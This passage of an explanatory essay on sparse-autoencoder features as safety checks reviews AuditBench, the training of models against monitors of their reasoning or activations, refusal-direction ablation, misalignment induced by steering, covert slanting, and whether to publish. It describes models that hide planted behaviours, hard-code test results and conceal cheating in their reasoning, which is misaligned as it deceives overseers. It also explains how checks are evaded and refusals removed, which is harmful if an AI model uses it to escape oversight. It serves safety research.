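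That last possibility is the hardest to test, because researchers rarely know what problems a real model has. They can instead plant a problem and see whether an auditor finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model, for example, subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another invents citations about AI safety. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviours when asked.

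The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could chat with the model and use one other tool. At the end of each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations for every combination of model and tool. The table gives some of the success rates.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
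| Making the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Writing the first words of the model's reply | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work without access to the audited model's internals. In each, a helper model writes many different prompts and returns the results to the auditor. Steering towards honesty hindered the auditor, because the steered models often falsely confessed to misbehaviour and the auditor wasted time investigating it.

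SAEs gave little benefit on any type of test model, though they did help with one that was sceptical of AI regulation when users asked about specific laws. The auditor found this behaviour in eight of 16 runs with the SAE and in one run without it. The active features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the auditor to ask about AI policy. But two of the prompt-based tools succeeded on the same model in 15 runs.

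Another model cheated on impossible programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test results. The SAE listed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditor didn't use this relevant clue and asked general questions about coding and puzzles. A feature label may identify the subject of a problem without revealing what the model does wrong.

The tool also measured the features on only 50 general prompts, which may not reveal a behaviour that needs a particular trigger. One test model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else, and none of the internal tools helped the auditor find this.

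Results were worse when the researchers used a stronger method to train the models not to confess. On these models, an auditor with an internal tool did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse on average than one with no additional tool. Success on easy test models is therefore weak evidence that a tool will work on a model that has learned to hide something.

AuditBench does not settle how useful SAEs are for auditing. All the main results come from one base model, and a more capable auditor might have made better use of the features. Narrow training may also make planted behaviours easier to find than those that arise naturally, in which case the success rates are too high. Tests of behaviour can miss problems too. Sheshadri and colleagues cite an earlier exercise in which auditors without access to the internals could not identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

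### When training uses the check

A check loses its independence if developers train the model to pass it. A recent example involves the reasoning that many models write before they answer, which developers read for signs of cheating, much as they might read features. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its reasoning as well.

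The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. During training, words related to cheating became 61% less common in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of cheating solutions whose reasoning did not mention the cheating rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline.

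The reasoning had become misleading. Suppose the 26% rise reflects the number of cheating solutions. For every 100 at the start, there would be 126 at the end. The number of cheating solutions openly mentioned in the reasoning would fall from about 89 to 80, while the number left unmentioned would rise from about 11 to 46. A developer who counted only words about cheating would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

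Results on written text apply to features only by analogy, but models can also be trained so that internal checks miss their misbehaviour. This happened when Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained a model directly to lower an activation monitor's score.

*CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, reports that including a monitor of the model's reasoning in the training reward can produce more capable and better-behaved agents if the optimisation is limited. In practice, it is difficult to know when to stop optimising.

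Developers can also weaken a check without putting it into the training reward. Suppose a check catches a problem 80% of the time, and a company retrains its model whenever the model fails the check. If retraining removes the problem, the check is working as it should. But if retraining leaves the problem in place and changes only whether the check detects it, each attempt gives the model another 20% chance of passing. After five attempts, the chance that the faulty model has passed at least once is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. The company should therefore find out why the model failed and confirm that the cause is gone, rather than retrain until the model passes.

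### Holding some measures back

Developers can keep some checks out of training. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and Anthropic says it did not use feature strengths as a training signal for Claude Mythos Preview. A developer could go further and reserve, like an ordinary test set, a set of features, probes and test prompts to be used only once, just before release.

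Reserving a check is a good answer to the problem of direct training, but it has limits. If the model fails the reserved check, the company will want to fix it, and the check then influences the next version. Later rounds therefore need checks that the company's engineers have not already used to decide what to change. Reserved checks also need to differ from the ones in regular use. Two probes trained on the same examples may respond to the same accidental clue, so a model that has learned to avoid one could pass both. A probe, a text description of the activations and a behavioural test on new prompts are less likely to all miss the same problem.

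Some evidence suggests that a new search can succeed after an old check has stopped working. When misalignment returned despite their penalty, Ustaomeroglu and Qu searched again and found more features. However, they knew to search because the model was already giving misaligned answers in ordinary tests.

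## Could the same tools make models more harmful?

Publishing a safety feature has a drawback, because a reserved check loses its value once other people know enough to train against it. A more direct worry is that anyone who can strengthen a safeguard can weaken it by the same means. In experiments, researchers have steered open models into harmful behaviour and removed their refusals with little effort. Anthropic replied in 2024 that users of its models can't alter features, and that people who hold a model's weights have simpler ways to remove safeguards. This reply is convincing for models available only through a company's service. It is weaker for models that anyone can download, and it doesn't cover misuse by the developer.

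### How far the tools are reversible

Researchers who use a feature for safety must know which direction controls a behaviour and how strongly to apply it. Someone who wants the opposite behaviour needs the same information. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), which uses SAE features to make models resist jailbreaks, acknowledges that subtracting its safety directions instead of adding them could make a model behave less safely.

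Searching for features that work is slow, because testing one can take over an hour and most candidates fail. A published list of the features that worked lets others skip that search. Attackers also have an easier task than developers, because they need only one direction that leads to misbehaviour, while developers have to block them all. In the BLOCK-EM experiments, misalignment returned through directions that the researchers had not penalised.

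However, changing the sign does not always reverse the effect. Vetter and colleagues took a Llama model that they had trained on bad medical advice and strengthened one feature that represents the assistant's claims about its role. This reduced misaligned answers from 22.9% to 1.7%. OpenAI repaired GPT-4o in a similar way, but subtracting the same kind of features from a well-behaved model did little to corrupt it. Some features are therefore useful for repair but of little use to an attacker. Conversely, in Qwen and Gemma 2, the features that caused the most misalignment did not reliably repair misaligned models when Vetter and colleagues subtracted them.

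### Weakening refusals

In 2024, Anthropic's researchers made Claude 3 Sonnet write a scam email by turning up a feature for such emails. They presume this feature normally helps the model recognise scams and warn people about them.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) suggested that refusals in general are easy to remove. In each of 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, the team found one direction that controlled whether the model refused. Removing it stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, had little effect on its other abilities, and was simpler than fine-tuning. Adding more of it made the model refuse even harmless requests.

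Strengthening refusals is much harder. When O'Brien and colleagues amplified a refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini, the model refused most harmless requests and lost much of its general knowledge. The two studies used different models and methods, but the contrast makes sense. Making a model comply with everything, as an attacker wants, takes no precision, while a developer needs it to refuse harmful requests and still answer the rest.

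Later work has revised the claim that refusal depends on a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 sets of requests that a model might decline, including harmful requests, questions too vague to answer and tasks beyond the model's abilities, and computed a separate direction for each set. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were almost at right angles.

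Yet adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the choice of direction mainly changed how it phrased the refusal. This may be because many of the SAE features active during refusal were shared across several kinds of request, while others were specific to one subject or style.

Removing a direction had a more selective effect. When Joad and colleagues ablated the direction for safety refusals, the models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests but still declined about 30% to 50% of vague or impossible requests. Refusal therefore has more components than the 2024 study suggested. However, the remaining refusals were not the ones that prevent harm, so this result offers developers little reassurance.

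Steering can also weaken refusals by accident. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering a model towards traits unrelated to safety changes how often jailbreaks succeed, partly because the steering directions overlap with the refusal direction. In a hypothetical example, if a direction for informal tone had a cosine similarity of −0.2 with the refusal direction, adding 10 units of informality would also remove 2 units of refusal. A company that steers its chatbot to be friendlier could make it less safe without noticing, so it should repeat its safety tests with the steering on.

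### Inducing harmful conduct

Steering can also make a model give harmful answers to ordinary questions, whereas removing its refusals only makes it comply with harmful requests. In Vetter and colleagues' tests on Gemma 3, steering with one feature produced misaligned answers far more often than fine-tuning on harmful data did.

That comparison overstates the advantage of steering. The fine-tuning data contained subtly bad advice, chosen to study misalignment as a side effect. Someone who wanted a malicious model could instead train it on openly malicious answers. The result also didn't hold in Qwen, where the strongest feature produced less misalignment than fine-tuning. The misalignment scores came from eight open-ended questions, and the steered Gemma model sometimes added that its cruel suggestions were hypothetical.

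*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises more concern about the content of the answers. The researchers steered models from several families and found broad misalignment on unrelated tasks. In qualitative comparisons, the steered models' harmful answers were more actionable than those of fine-tuned models. But the researchers built their steering directions by subtracting a base model's activations from those of a fine-tuned version, so an attacker using the same approach would have to fine-tune a model first or get the direction from someone who had.

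### Tilting opinions unnoticed

A slight, consistent political bias in a chatbot may be harder for users to notice than a scam email. Ryzhenkov and Volkov, of the AI safety organisation Palisade Research, say feature steering could produce biased opinions, as well as code that hides subtle errors.

The evidence that this would work is mixed. Anthropic's tests on Claude 3 Sonnet shifted the model's answers on political subjects, but adjusting a feature for one issue often changed its answers on another, which would make the bias easier to spot. Changing the prompt had similar effects, so an operator who wants a slanted chatbot can instead put instructions in the hidden prompt that many services place before a conversation.

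An operator who wanted to slant a model's answers secretly could hide a steering direction more easily than a hidden prompt. Users sometimes trick a model into repeating its prompt, and employees can leak the text or recognise it at a glance. A steering direction is a list of numbers, so the model has no written instruction to repeat. An outsider would have to compare many answers to detect the slant.

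### Testing Anthropic's reply

Anthropic pointed to its users' lack of access and to the simpler methods. It also noted that the work added no capabilities to the model and only identified the parts involved in abilities the model already had.

The strength of the reply depends on who might misuse the tools.

| Person | What they can do without features | What features add |
|---|---|---|
| User of a hosted model | Write jailbreak prompts | No direct control, because the activations are out of reach |
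| Anyone with a downloadable model | Fine-tune the safeguards away | A quicker or more precise method, especially with a public dictionary |
| Developer | Retrain the model or change its hidden prompt | A change that appears in neither the training data nor the prompt |

A list of features doesn't let outsiders change those features in a hosted model such as Claude. But users do influence the model's activations through what they write. Arditi and colleagues analysed jailbreaks that append a specially built string to a request, and found that these strings suppress the refusal direction. Users who append such strings can get a result similar to steering, though they aren't steering the model in the researchers' sense.

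For downloadable models, the reply concerns *added* risk, meaning the risk due to the new tool. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that 1,000 people want to remove a model's safeguards and 900 of them can already do it by fine-tuning. An easier tool can help at most the other 100, however dangerous the resulting model is. It may also attract people who would not have bothered before. The total risk depends on what the model can do without safeguards, so it can grow with each more capable release even if the tool adds little.

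Ryzhenkov and Volkov of Palisade agree with Anthropic on this point. They note that efficient fine-tuning already strips the safety training from downloadable models, and they conclude that Anthropic's method introduces no new risk of that kind. Arditi and colleagues concede that their own work makes safeguards marginally easier to remove, but they do not think it substantially changes the risk of releasing a model's weights.

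Arditi and colleagues needed only a contrast between two sets of prompts to remove refusals, which suggests that sparse autoencoders are not essential for doing so. But the simplest methods can also come from interpretability research, so their existence does not show that the field as a whole is free of responsibility for making models more harmful.

Dictionaries matter more for behaviours that are harder to isolate with a few prompts. Training a dictionary for a large model takes a lot of computing power, but Vetter and colleagues could use existing public dictionaries for all four of their models. Because others can also skip this most demanding step, the argument that simpler methods exist is weaker for these models than it was for Claude 3 Sonnet.

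The reply does not cover the developer, who has the weights and the dictionary and controls what users receive. A dishonest company could slant the model's opinions or make it flatter customers so that they spend more. It could also cheat on outside safety tests. In Anthropic's experiments, inhibiting evaluation awareness made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave more often, so a company might strengthen that awareness while outsiders test the model and switch the steering off afterwards. This case is hypothetical, but it gives outside testers a reason to confirm that they are testing the same system the public will use, including any steering.

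### Helping capabilities more than safety

Interpretability could also cause harm without an attacker. If it shows developers how to build more powerful models, it could speed up AI progress more than it improves safety. The pseudonymous writer plex makes this argument in *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy* (2024). Landing a rocket at a chosen place on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city, and plex suspects that AI companies likewise have a reason besides safety to support research into how their models work.

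Ryzhenkov and Volkov warn that advances in interpretability could make downloadable models better at hacking and other risky tasks, which they consider a more serious concern than the removal of safeguards. They also expected that within one to two years developers would be able to adapt models more easily by using features to specify the behaviour they want, perhaps without any fine-tuning data.

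Steering has not yet replaced older methods, and it still scored below both fine-tuning and prompting in Arad and colleagues' tests. Features have helped developers in smaller ways. The Qwen team used them to reduce unwanted language switching and mistaken refusals, which improves a product without giving it dangerous new skills.

Interpretability in a broader sense has contributed more. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts of Stanford University credits sustained study of attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates tokens to one another, with many fundamental improvements. He wants researchers to look for methods that lead clearly from analysis to better models. Potts counts such improvements as a success of the field, while plex worries about them.

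*The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* takes the opposite view from plex. It draws on debates in biosecurity to argue that interpretability tools improve safety much more than capabilities if people use them correctly. It accepts that this is not true of every tool.

### Whether to publish

In 2023 the AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan collected arguments and opinions in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of interpretability that tries to work out a network's computations in detail. Publication lets more people build on a result, find its mistakes and enter the field. But developers may also use the result to make models more capable, and publication cannot be undone.

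Hobbhahn and Chan knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable. They found two papers on improving models whose authors confirmed that a core motivation had been Anthropic's interpretability research on *induction heads*, parts of a model that continue patterns seen earlier in the text. Finding so few examples did not reassure them, because they expected tools that are more useful for safety to be more useful for capabilities too. Interpretability research might have had little effect on capabilities only because it was not yet good enough to have a large effect on anything.

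The researchers they asked disagreed widely:

- **Richard Ngo** favoured publishing almost everything and thought there were much bigger things to worry about.
- **Neel Nanda** opposed secrecy because the field needs to grow. He thought the choice of research mattered more than the decision to publish it, since work that would do harm if published is usually not worth doing.
- **Stephen Casper** observed that methods for making networks more interpretable often make them perform worse, which is a reason to publish those methods.
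- **Lucius Bushnaq** expected that anyone who understood models well enough to detect deception would also learn how to make them much more capable. He wanted researchers to establish confidentiality agreements before they reached that point.
- **Nate Soares** would ideally have a large community that shares its results internally, keeps them from the rest of the world and promises not to use them to advance capabilities.

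Much of the disagreement is about the future. Nanda and Bushnaq both thought that interpretability had achieved too little by 2023 to affect capabilities much, but they differed on how much secrecy to accept in case it later succeeded. For existing feature methods, the case for publishing is strong. Outside researchers working with public models and dictionaries discovered many of the weaknesses of feature checks, including misleading labels and rankings that miss important features. Developers would otherwise have had to find these faults themselves, or might have relied on the checks without knowing about them.

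Hobbhahn and Chan recommended deciding case by case how widely to share research. A researcher would first show risky work to a few trusted people and publish low-risk work widely. They considered detection methods, such as probes, relatively safe. The risk of SAE features is harder to judge because each dictionary entry includes both a detector and a direction for steering. A good detector is often a poor means of control, but if the whole dictionary is published, readers can look for features that work well for both.

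### What researchers hold back

Templeton and colleagues withheld some details of Claude 3 Sonnet for "both safety and competitive reasons". They did not report the model's size and left the units off some plots. They described features for biological weapons, deception and backdoors, but the risk was small because Anthropic keeps the model's weights private. They refer readers to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, which describes the company's policy of steadily releasing safety research that it thinks has broad value.

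Vetter and colleagues worked with downloadable models, so they had to set different limits on what to release. They withhold their misaligned models and the datasets that cause misalignment, but publish their code and a list of the features that worked. They argue that the benefits outweigh a marginal risk, since fine-tuning attacks are already public. This argument is reasonable for Llama and Qwen, where steering gave an attacker little or no advantage over fine-tuning, but less convincing for Gemma 3, where steering was much more effective.

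*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* redacts potentially harmful text from its examples and recommends additional safeguards that check a model's output. Redaction prevents a paper from spreading the harmful text itself. Output checks protect the users of a service, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out.

Hobbhahn and Chan give another reason for holding details back, which they call "leaking the alignment test set". Companies may train their models against any published tool for detecting deception. A developer can prevent this without keeping its method secret. It can explain how it finds features and how often its checks fail, but keep private the features and prompts it reserves for the final test before release. Outsiders then can't verify that test, so the developer would need to show the details to an independent auditor.
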